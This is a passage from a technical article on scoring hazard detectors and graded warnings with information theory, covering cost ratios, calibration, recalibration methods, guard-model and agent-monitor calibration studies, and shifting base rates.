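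At a cost ratio of 100, an overseer should act when the chance of an intrusion is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Neither detector's alert raises the chance that far, so neither detector has any value to this overseer. The thorough detector still provides 88 bits of information per million cases and the quiet one 61, out of the 181 bits of uncertainty about the hazard.

Two alerts can also be equally informative but differ in value to an overseer. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) repeats an example from Rauh and colleagues in which two signals mirror each other. In an alert version of the example, half of all cases are hazardous. One detector catches 90% of hazards and raises no false alarms, and the other catches every hazard but flags 10% of harmless cases. Each provides 0.76 bits per case. If a correct decision is worth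 2 points in a hazardous case and 1 point in a harmless one, an overseer who follows the alerts earns an average of 1.40 points per case with the first detector and 1.45 with the second. If both kinds of correct decision were worth the same, the two detectors would be equally useful.

A second example from Rauh and colleagues goes further, because there the signal with more information is worth less. Suppose that a quarter of cases are intrusions, three eighths are equipment faults and three eighths are normal. The overseer can either restart the machine, which cures a fault, or isolate it, which stops an intrusion. The right response earns 1 point, and in a normal case both responses are harmless and earn nothing. Two detectors are available:

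| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions flagged | all | all |
| Faults flagged | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Normal cases flagged | 1 in 3 | none |
| Mutual information per case | 0.31 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Points per case | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Detector B provides twice the information because it never flags a normal case, so the overseer learns much more about which cases are normal. But the overseer gains nothing from recognising a normal case. It would help to distinguish faults from intrusions, but B flags most faults along with the intrusions. An overseer with no detector who restarted every machine would also earn 0.375 points, so B's extra information has no value here.

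If intrusions are the hazard and everything else counts as harmless, the two detectors have identical confusion matrices. Both catch every intrusion and flag a third of the other cases. Every score in the earlier sections would be the same for both, since they differ only in which harmless cases they flag. The evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring information about the distinction that the decision depends on. Among faults and intrusions alone, A provides 0.42 bits per case and B provides 0.17.

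A detector with more mutual information at every base rate can still lead to worse decisions. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) notes that one signal can have at least as much mutual information as another whatever the mix of cases and still not be better in Blackwell's sense. Suppose one detector is right 89% of the time for both hazardous and harmless cases, while another gives a definite and always correct answer in 60% of cases and no answer in the other 40%. The second has more mutual information at every base rate. But if half of the cases are hazardous and both kinds of error are equally bad, an overseer makes the right decision 89% of the time with the first detector and only 80% of the time with the second, because the overseer has to guess whenever the second gives no answer.

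### Mutual information as a sum over cost ratios

These examples all fix the overseer's costs. When the costs are left open, mutual information equals a signal's total saving over all cost ratios, as noted in the previous section for the running example. This follows from a short calculation with log loss, which is −ln q when the hazard is present and −ln(1 − q) when it is absent, where q is the stated probability of a hazard.

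We can scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is (1 − c)/c, and an overseer should act when the probability of a hazard is above c. We can then take one overseer for every value of c between 0 and 1, all of whom believe the stated probability q, and weight each overseer's losses by 1/(c(1 − c)).

If the hazard is present, the overseers whose c is above q fail to act. Each loses 1 − c, which after weighting is 1/c. The total is

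∫ from q to 1 of (1/c) dc = −ln q

If the hazard is absent, the overseers whose c is below q act needlessly. Each loses c, which after weighting is 1/(1 − c). The total is

∫ from 0 to q of 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q)

Under log loss, the best forecast q without a detector is the base rate, and the average penalty is the entropy of the hazard. With a detector, the best q is the probability of a hazard given the alert or silence, and the average penalty is the conditional entropy. The difference between the two penalties is the mutual information, which is how much the detector reduces the average penalty for the overseers as a group. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) gives the general result that when the log score measures the quality of a forecast, the value of information is Shannon's mutual information.

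The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) spreads the overseers evenly over a logarithmic scale of cost ratios, so we can break down the thorough detector's lead of 27 bits per million cases by cost ratio. The quiet detector is ahead by about 1.3 bits between cost ratios of 143 and 345, and the thorough one is ahead by about 28.3 bits above 345, with roughly two thirds of that coming from ratios above 10,000. C_ID is therefore higher for the thorough detector partly because the sum includes many overseers for whom a miss is catastrophic.

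Narrowing the range of cost ratios can reverse the ranking, as it did for the running example's detector and the stricter one. If an evaluator knows only that the ratio is between 100 and 500, and spreads the overseers evenly over that range on the same logarithmic scale, the quiet detector saves more in total. If the range extends to 1,000, the thorough detector saves more. So it matters much more whether ratios near 1,000 are plausible than whether ratios of a million are.

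Other weights give other measures of information. Flores and colleagues show that weighting every value of c equally produces the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Equal weighting puts only 1% of the weight on cost ratios above 99. Under the Brier score, the thorough detector's saving is only 0.2% larger than the quiet one's, compared with 44% larger under mutual information. For this pair, almost all of the thorough detector's apparent superiority therefore depends on the choice of weight.

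*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* puts both measures in one family. It builds on Morris DeGroot's 1962 definition of the information in an observation as the reduction it brings in the lowest achievable expected loss. Each way of measuring loss yields its own kind of information, and a weight function over cost ratios completely determines its behaviour. The paper describes this function as a knob the user can adjust to choose what to measure. C_ID is objective in the sense that two evaluators with the same data will get the same number, but that number still depends on a decision about whose costs count.

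### Information or usefulness

Hydrologists have a related disagreement about river and rainfall forecasts. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010) argue in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory* that the information in a forecast should be the central measure of its quality. They start from a score based on relative entropy, which penalises a forecast according to how little probability it gave to what happened.

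Under this score, a forecast that claims certainty gets an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong. Yes-or-no forecasts are still common, and people judge them far more mildly. Weijs and colleagues offer two explanations: either users treat such forecasts as uncertain even though the forecaster doesn't say so, or they judge them by the results of some decision. Likewise, an overseer who took every alert from the thorough detector as proof of an intrusion would get an infinite penalty on almost any day. The detector has a C_ID of 0.487 only for an overseer who reads each alert as a 0.49% probability of intrusion.

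Their second argument is that when modellers fit a forecasting system to past data, tuning it to give the most useful results for society also trains a hidden decision model. Weijs and colleagues expect this to lose or distort some of the information in the data and to increase overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the sample. The resulting forecasts may even be less useful.

Suppose a modeller fits a system for a user who acts whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. Forecasts of 3% and 90% lead to the same action, so the fitting process does not reward the system for distinguishing them. A second user, who acts only above 50%, then gets forecasts from a system that was not trained to separate probabilities above that threshold from those below it. If the modeller had fitted the system to maximise information, both users could have applied their own thresholds to the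 same probabilities.

This is a good argument for forecasters with many users, and the sum over cost ratios supports it, because a gain in information is a gain in that total. It is weaker for a single overseer choosing between two finished alerts. The threshold is already set, so the loss that Weijs and colleagues warn about has already happened, and the overseer's own costs are the best basis for the choice. Fitting for information also has a drawback when a model is too simple to learn everything, because the model, like detector B, may get better at distinctions that none of its users need. Weijs and colleagues conclude that forecasts should state probabilities explicitly, which removes much of the conflict, since users can then apply their own costs.

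### The informativeness gap

Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank most pairs of alerts, and mutual information gives a ranking that may be wrong for a particular overseer. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) propose a measure called the informativeness gap in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* The gap of forecaster A over forecaster B is the largest advantage in expected payoff that A offers over B in any decision problem. To keep the gap finite, they consider only problems in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 depending on whether the event happens.

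Each pair of forecasters has two gaps, A over B and B over A. If the gap of A over B is zero, B is at least as good as A for every decision maker. If both gaps are large, each forecaster is much better than the other for some decision maker. Feng and colleagues prove that it is enough to search decision problems with two actions and a single probability threshold. Up to a change of scale, the gap is therefore the largest difference between the two forecasters' value curves, which the previous section described.

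When overseers read each alert and silence at its true probability, the thorough detector's gap over the quiet one is 5.8 per million cases, with its biggest advantage at a cost ratio of about 333,000. The quiet detector's gap over the thorough one is 4.1 per million, with its biggest advantage at a cost ratio of about 202. By this measure the two are fairly evenly matched, and replacing either with the other would leave someone meaningfully worse off.

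Feng and colleagues tested the measure on four language models' probability forecasts for ten kinds of weather and Bitcoin events, which gave 60 pairs of forecasters. One model was rarely at least as good as the other in every decision problem. But in over 80% of pairs, one of the two gaps was at most 0.05, so one model was never much worse than the other. In nearly all pairs, one gap was at most 0.1, and in almost 60% of those the other gap was larger than 0.1, so one model was clearly preferable.

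In one comparison of two models' rain forecasts on a single day, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252). Qwen-Plus had a slightly smaller calibration error (0.358 against 0.365), so its stated probabilities were a little closer to the observed frequencies. The gap was 0.215 for Gemini over Qwen and 0.082 for Qwen over Gemini, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the measure favours Gemini.

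The paper's own curves suggest more caution. Gemini's advantage is greatest for a user who acts when the stated chance of rain is above 65%, and Qwen's for one who acts above 23%. The two models are about equal near 50%. Anyone who would rather carry an umbrella needlessly than get wet acts at a probability below 50%, and would usually do better with Qwen. Overseers of hazards nearly always consider misses worse than false alarms, so they should look at the thresholds where each model has the advantage as well as how large that advantage is.

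The small size of the gap is also a problem for rare hazards. If both detectors' probabilities are accurate, the gap can't exceed 2b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 that is 20 per million, so even a perfect detector and a useless one would count as interchangeable at a tolerance of 0.05. The same is true for any hazard rarer than about 1 in 40. Dividing the gap by its maximum would help, and would give 0.29 and 0.20 for the thorough and quiet detectors. Such small gaps are also hard to estimate. The general guarantee that Feng and colleagues prove requires a number of cases that grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, or around a trillion cases for an error of one in a million.

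Unlike Blackwell's theorem, the measure covers forecasters whose stated probabilities are wrong. It assumes that users take those probabilities at face value, so it counts the harm from misplaced trust as well as the benefit of information. By this measure, some common methods for correcting a forecaster's probabilities made the forecasts less useful for certain decisions.

Very small errors can matter. Suppose an event happens half of the time. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 51% when the event is not going to happen and 49% when it is. The second is perfectly informative, since anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every case. But a user who trusts the numbers and acts only when the forecast is above 50% would be wrong every time, and the gap of the first forecaster over the second is about a half. Feng and colleagues use this example to prove that no measure can track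 the gap faithfully and also change only slightly when the stated probabilities change slightly.

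## Calibration of graded warnings

A graded warning attaches a score or a probability to each case instead of raising a plain alert. The probability can be fully informative and still mislead anyone who believes it. For example, a forecaster who gives 49% before every event and 51% whenever nothing happens distinguishes the two perfectly, but the percentages are wrong. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a filter for unsafe chatbot answers and argues that a yes-or-no label hides how uncertain the filter is. Its developers had chatbots continue from the same opening many times, estimated the chance of an unsafe answer from the results, and trained the filter to predict that chance.

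Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector assigns a 20% probability of hazard to each of 500 cases, about 100 of them should turn out to be hazardous.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the surprise, in bits, of an overseer who believes the stated probability q:

score = −log₂ q if the hazard is present, −log₂(1 − q) if it is absent

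This score is the log loss from the earlier sections, converted to bits, and lower is better. A 90% warning scores 0.15 bits if the hazard is present and 3.32 bits if it is absent. A 99.9% warning scores 9.97 bits if the hazard is absent.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, a property statisticians call strict propriety. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes a hazard has an 8.3% chance of occurring can expect a score of 0.41 bits by stating 8.3%, 1 bit by stating 50% and 3.06 bits by stating 90%.

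### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

The average score has three parts, which Allan Murphy identified for the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits the same way, and Weijs and colleagues interpret the parts in bits. To calculate them, group the cases by stated probability. For each group, let w be its share of all cases, q the stated probability and o the share of the group that turned out to be hazardous. Let b be the base rate and D(x‖y) the relative entropy between two probabilities of a hazard, x and y. Then

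average score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

uncertainty = entropy of the hazard

resolution = sum over groups of w × D(o‖b)

reliability = sum over groups of w × D(o‖q)

Uncertainty is the score of someone who states the base rate for every case. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in how often hazards occur, and Weijs and colleagues call it the correct information in the forecasts. Reliability is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which they call the wrong information. Its best value is zero, so they remark that "unreliability" would be a more accurate name. A perfectly reliable forecast can still be useless. Bröcker's example is the base rate, which is always reliable but not informative.

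Resolution is the mutual information between the warning score and the hazard, because it averages the information gained from each output. The average log score is therefore the hazard's entropy, minus this mutual information, plus a penalty for miscalibration.

Mutual information cannot detect miscalibration because the stated probability q appears only in the penalty. Mutual information depends on which cases share a label and how many of them are hazardous. A detector could mark the same group "90%", "8%" or "amber" and have the same mutual information each time, even though the overseer would read a different label. Relabelling can lower mutual information only if it merges groups that had different labels.

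ECMWF's *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (2025) makes the same separation for weather forecasts. It treats resolution as a system's true predictive ability and recommends assessing it separately from improvements from calibration.

### An alert labelled 90%

Suppose the running example's detector labels each alert "90% likely" and gives each case without an alert the correct probability of about 0.01%. Only 8.3% of the alerts are true. The table compares an overseer who believes these labels with one who has correct labels and one who has no detector. Values are in bits per case.

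| | No detector | Alert labelled 8.3% | Alert labelled 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.0288 |
| Average score | 0.0114 | 0.0060 | 0.0348 |

Each mislabelled alert adds 2.65 bits to the overseer's expected log loss. Alerts make up 1.089% of cases, so the average increase is 0.029 bits per case, about five times the information that the detector provides. An overseer who believes the label has three times the expected log loss of one who ignores the detector and assumes the base rate.

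An overseer who believes the 90% label would also have no reason to suspect a problem. They would think 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after an alert, but their average surprise on learning the truth would be 3.06 bits. Weijs and colleagues call these the perceived and the true uncertainty.

A smaller exaggeration does much less harm. Any label from 0.1% to about 46% would leave the overseer better off than having no detector. The 90% label would be correct if 1 case in 11 were hazardous, so a developer could arrive at it honestly by testing the detector on a set with that proportion of hazards.

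The advice to ignore the mislabelled alert applies to an average over all cost ratios, which is what the logarithmic score measures. The wrong label changes decisions only for overseers whose cost ratio is between 0.11 and 11.1, who should act on a 90% chance of a hazard but not on an 8.3% chance. An overseer for whom a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would investigate every alert, whichever label it has. The wrong label could still harm this overseer by making them drop more urgent work.

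Many overseers discount the numbers they are given. Weijs and colleagues call this "unconscious statistical post-processing" and cite the flood forecasts for Grand Forks, North Dakota, as a case where some users instead took the numbers literally. They argue that the forecaster should make the correction, because users should not have to guess what a forecast means. An overseer who discounts the 90% label by exactly the right amount recovers only the 0.0055 bits per case, because removing wrong information adds no correct information.

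### How recalibration works

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to fit a rule that converts the detector's scores into probabilities matching those outcomes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several such methods, including Platt scaling and temperature scaling.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × score + B))

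A stretches or compresses the scores, and B shifts them up or down. The score is often the log-odds of the old probability q, ln(q / (1 − q)). The mislabelled alert has log-odds of 2.20 and should have −2.41, while the silence is correct at −9.20. Setting A to 0.60 and B to −3.72 corrects the alert and leaves the silence unchanged. Temperature scaling adjusts only A, so it could not make this correction.

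Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose three equally large groups, in order of rising score, have hazard rates of 4%, 10% and 6%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both 8%. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the score rises. The result is a staircase in which cases on the same step get the same probability, which can discard some information.

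*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to bring the scores of three AI judges, which had been too strict, into line with those of medical experts. The researchers fitted the corrections to 300 expert scores of AI diagnoses and 30 expert evaluations of diagnoses made on the ward. The corrections removed the average difference between judges and experts, but they compressed the range of scores because they raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5.

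Isotonic regression is flexible, so with little data its steps may follow chance patterns. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both substantially reduced the average gap between stated and observed probabilities for the risk scores in *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use software tools. Its developers chose Platt scaling partly because they had few cases for calibration.

Neither method makes a detector better at telling hazards from harmless cases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, proves that recalibration leaves the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate unchanged at every threshold, except where isotonic regression merges scores. In the running example this ratio is 90, and it would have to exceed 999 for more than half of the alerts to be true.

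*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies software that supervises AI agents in a simulated environment and can let an agent continue, hand its task to an expert or stop. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the software's decisions, because many agents with the same high risk of failure needed different treatment. When another failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping in 48%. Retraining the software to predict the benefit of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, cut the average loss relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

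Recalibration still helps overseers who calculate a threshold from how bad each kind of error would be. An overseer who decides this way to act whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 2% needs the probabilities to be right. Zhang and colleagues consider thresholds that someone can choose freely. For a person who tunes such a threshold on past outcomes, relabeling the scores without changing their order leads to an equivalent threshold.

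### How much labelled data it needs

For rare hazards, alerts are much easier to recalibrate than silences. In the running example, an overseer who checked 100 alerts would find about 8 true ones and could estimate their precision to within about 5 percentage points. Even labeling the alerts 3% or 14% would lose less than a tenth of the information the detector provides. But the overseer would have to check nearly 99,000 silences to find ten missed hazards.

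Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of harmless cases needed to choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below a target. The safest choice is the highest score among the sampled harmless cases. For a 5% target, this threshold is too low if none of the n sampled cases comes from the top 5% of harmless scores. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. The same calculation requires 299 harmless cases for a 1% target and 2,995 for 0.1%. These sample sizes don't indicate how many hazards the detector will catch.

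Calibration cases must be independent and resemble those the detector will be used on. Gao tested monitors that use the internal activity of AI agents, and counted repeated attempts at one task as a single case. One benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few even for a target false positive rate of 10%, which needs 29. On another, thresholds set for a 10% rate gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Thresholds therefore have to be recalibrated when conditions shift.

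### Expected calibration error and rare hazards

Most studies report calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts cases into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and measures the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Many studies of classifiers instead compare the confidence in the chosen answer with how often that answer is right.

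ECE weights each gap by its share of cases, so it is a poor summary for rare hazards. In the example of the alert labelled 90%, the gap is 82 percentage points for alerts and zero for silences. Alerts are 1.089% of cases, so the ECE is 0.9%. This looks excellent because many researchers consider only values above 10% poor, but an overseer who believes the label does worse than one with no detector. A forecaster who states the base rate for every case gets a perfect ECE of 0.

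*MIRROR* (2026), an AI system that reads medical images, shows that good ECE and Brier scores can mean little. Its ECE was 0.018 and its Brier score was 0.045, averaged over many findings, most of them rare. Predicting each finding's base rate without looking at the image would have given a Brier score only 0.0019 worse. The researchers recommend always reporting such scores next to that baseline.

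*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists other weaknesses. Bins with few cases give erratic results, and the same detector's ECE tends to fall as the evaluator adds data.

In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) studied detectors that search computer logs for faults, and measured calibration separately for the detectors' wrong answers. In one experiment, the detectors had almost perfect accuracy and very small expected calibration error (ECE), but their average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the models grew. Calibration errors were also much larger for abnormal logs than for normal ones.

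These findings are less alarming than they appear, because a perfectly calibrated detector of rare hazards is also very confident when it misses one. In the running example, the correct label for silence is 99.99% harmless, and all ten missed hazards in 100,000 cases get that label. An overseer cannot tell in advance which silences are misses, so it is better to check each label against the frequency of hazards among all the cases that receive it. The reliability term measures the mismatch in bits, and evaluators can report it next to the resolution.

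### Probabilities from language models

Guard models are language models that classify a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. Their developers usually calculate a probability from the scores the model gives to those two words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. Most of the probabilities they examined closely were between 90% and 100%, and the models were overconfident. On requests written to get around safety rules, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

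Newer guard models are not much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 of them on seven benchmarks and reports average ECE values from 8.75%, for the model it introduces, to 25.8%. Llama Guard 4 has the median ECE, 12.7%, but its log loss is 1.69, or about 2.4 bits per case assuming the usual natural logarithms. Stating 50% for every case would give a log loss of only 1 bit. Its Brier score of 0.127 is much better than the 0.25 from a constant 50%, so the large log loss probably comes from a small number of extremely confident mistakes. Platt or temperature scaling could remove much of this loss, but ECE alone would not reveal the problem.

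A language model can also state a probability in words, as monitors do when their designers ask for a suspicion score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25%. Doing worse than that baseline doesn't prove miscalibration, because a model that got half of the answers right and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.25. Only a score above 0.25, such as Flash-Lite's, proves that a model is miscalibrated.

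Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied a much harder kind of forecast. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and gave a probability for each. The researchers removed 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

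The model's ranking of the problems still carried some information. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

The researchers group the forecasts into five bands, which is enough to split the score into uncertainty (0.48 bits per problem), resolution (0.06) and reliability (0.90). Anyone who took the probabilities at face value would have lost about 14 times as much information as the forecasts could provide. Even the resolution is doubtful, since chance alone would produce about 0.03 bits with 87 problems in five bands. The test included only problems with a stated probability of at least 50%, so it does not show how the model would rate problems it considers hopeless.

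Recalibrating these forecasts by dividing each stated probability by six would remove most of the error, but it would not help the model recognise which problems it can solve. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Someone who knew this could predict the mistakes, but no adjustment of the 80% would reveal the pattern.

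### A miscalibrated AI that improved people's calibration

Better calibrated labels are not always better for the people who read them. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 300 online participants, all novices, looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts.

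Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells with neither the AI nor the answers, for a possible bonus of $4 that depended on their Brier score. The main comparison was between the first stage and 120 new cells from the last stage.

The AI was an image classifier that was about 94% accurate, and each participant saw its predictions in one of three forms. One group of 100 saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it on human probability judgments. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the cells. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Recalibration cut the AI's own calibration error, the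 reliability part of the Brier score, from 0.036 to 0.005. It didn't change how the cells ranked by probability, so both sets of probabilities were equally informative apart from rounding.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell by 0.020, from 0.063 to 0.041, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.011 to 0.030. The error barely changed in the other two groups, which had started at about the same level.

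The researchers also fitted a curve that multiplies a person's stated log-odds by a number α to match how often the cells were blasts. An α of 1 means the person is neither too certain nor too cautious, and a lower α means they are too certain. In the group that saw cautious probabilities, α rose from 0.29 before they saw the AI to 0.55 afterwards, so they were still too certain, but less than before. Leaving aside a small overall bias, a cell that these participants called 90% likely to be a blast was one about 65% of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards.

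The participants had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy started between 67% and 70% and rose by about three or four percentage points in every group. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group that saw cautious probabilities, but the difference from the other groups was small enough to be chance. Hegeman and colleagues also recalibrated everyone's judgments and compared them using Blackwell's criterion. The judgments were slightly more informative at the end, by about the same amount in each group.

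The cautious probabilities probably helped because the novices started out giving extreme answers, at most 10% or at least 90%, almost half of the time. An AI that was just as certain, even with good reason, did not give them examples of less certain answers. A group that started out too cautious might have benefited from more extreme probabilities.

The experiment measured what people had learned by testing them without the AI, so it does not show that overseers should receive miscalibrated warnings while they work. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI's help when its advice was more extreme than its accuracy justified. Their experiment lasted one session and used one task, one AI and equal numbers of blasts and other cells, so it leaves open whether the effect lasts or extends to rare hazards. The researchers recommend keeping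 the AI's calibrated probability available to users and openly identifying any version altered for teaching.

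## Hazards and detectors that change over time

A detector stays calibrated only while conditions stay the same. Intruders change their methods, hospitals start to admit sicker patients and vendors update their software, and any of these can change how informative an alert is. Often the overseer notices only a change in the number of alerts, which can have several causes.

### Three kinds of change

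The base rate changes when the hazard becomes more or less common. The detection rate falls when the hazard takes a new form that the detector recognises less often. Updating the detector or changing its threshold can change both error rates. A new kind of harmless activity, such as a backup job that resembles data theft, can raise the false positive rate. The table applies one change at a time to 100,000 cases of the running example.

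| | No change | Base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | Detection rate falls from 90% to 50% | False positive rate rises from 1% to 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,089 | 1,890 | 1,049 | 1,890 |
| Hits | 90 | 900 | 50 | 90 |
| Misses | 10 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 48% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Uncertainty coefficient | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

A wave of attacks and a noisier detector would each produce 1,890 alerts. Checking 20 of them would usually show which one is the cause, because about ten would be true if there were a wave of attacks and about one if the detector had become noisier.

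The fall in the detection rate lowers the uncertainty coefficient the most and is the hardest change to see. The number of alerts drops by 40, only slightly more than its chance variation of about 33. Precision falls from 8.3% to 4.8%, but it would fall by the same amount if the detector still caught 90% of hazards and hazards had become 45% rarer. Only the product of the base rate and the detection rate can be estimated from the alerts alone. Telling the two apart requires some count of the misses, which are among the cases that raised no alert.

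An organisation can isolate changes in the detector more easily if it keeps old cases with known outcomes. It can then measure the effect of an update by running the old and new versions on those cases, and the effect of changes in the world by running the old version on recent cases.

### Information against the base rate

If the error rates stay fixed, a graph of mutual information against the base rate is an arch. For the running example's detector, mutual information is zero when no cases or all cases are hazardous, because there is then nothing to learn. It peaks at the detector's channel capacity of 0.72 bits per case when just under half of cases are hazardous. The uncertainty coefficient peaks at a lower base rate, reaching about 0.75 when a fifth of cases are hazardous. Benish drew similar curves for three heart disease tests in *The Use of Information Graphs to Evaluate and Compare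 Diagnostic Tests* (2002) to show how strongly a test's information depends on the prior probability of disease.

Most overseers of rare hazards are on the steep left side of the arch. There, if the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1% and the error rates stay the same, the information from the running example's detector increases from 0.0055 to 0.051 bits per case.

Gu and colleagues argue that it is safer to compare detectors by their C_ID scores than to rely on the scores themselves, because the relative C_ID of different detectors is fairly stable if the base rate changes a little. They support this with a graph of four detectors whose C_ID curves do not cross at any base rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.

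The four detectors are a weak test of the claim. They cover every combination of 1% and 10% false positive rates with 1% and 10% miss rates, so there are six pairs of detectors to compare. In five of the pairs, one detector is at least as good on both error rates, so by Blackwell's theorem it provides at least as much information at every base rate and the curves cannot cross. In the remaining pair, one detector has 1% false positives and 10% misses, and the other has 10% false positives and 1% misses. Their curves meet at a base rate of 50%, outside the range of the graph.

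Other pairs of detectors do cross within the range. For example, a selective detector might catch only half of all hazards but flag just 1 in 100,000 harmless cases. The table compares its uncertainty coefficient with the running example's.

| Base rate | Running example | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

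The ranking reverses at a base rate of about 1 in 1,700. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' claim, which covers only small changes in the base rate, because a small change can reverse the ranking only near a crossing point. But the base rate of attacks on a network can easily change tenfold, and few organisations know theirs to within a factor of ten. Before choosing, a buyer can calculate both curves over the plausible range of base rates. If the curves cross within that range, the better choice depends on a base rate that the buyer does not know.

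### Why pooled scores mislead

Evaluators often put cases from many months or places into a single confusion matrix. If the base rate differs between those months or places, a useless detector can score well on the pooled matrix.

Suppose 0.1% of cases are hazardous in one period and 10% in the next, with 100,000 cases in each. A detector never fires in the first period and fires on every case in the second. It cannot distinguish a hazardous case from a harmless one in either period. Yet its pooled detection rate is 99%, because 10,000 of the 10,100 hazards fall in the second period, and its pooled false positive rate is 47%. The pooled uncertainty about the hazard is 0.289 bits per case, and the alerts remove 0.048 bits (17%) of it.

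An overseer who doesn't know which period it is gains those 0.048 bits, because an alert shows that it is the dangerous one. An overseer who already knows the period learns nothing from the detector, because its alerts carry no information about the hazard beyond which period it is.

The remedy is conditional mutual information, which measures what the alert adds for someone who already knows a third fact. To calculate it, work out the mutual information within each period and average the results, weighted by each period's share of cases:

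I(hazard; alert | period) = sum over periods of share × mutual information within the period

In this example it is zero. By the chain rule, the information in the period and the alert together equals the information in the period alone plus the conditional information in the alert. Benish applies the same rule to a sequence of medical tests. In the study of blood clots in the leg, the blood test provided 0.125 bits by itself but added only 0.086 bits for a doctor who already had the risk score.

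Pooling also distorts the scores of good detectors. If the running example's detector works in both periods, its pooled mutual information is 0.207 bits per case, and its conditional mutual information given the period is 0.176. The difference of 0.031 bits arises because alerts are more frequent in the dangerous period and so carry some information about the period. Dividing the conditional figure by the uncertainty that remains once the period is known, 0.240 bits, gives a coefficient of 0.73.

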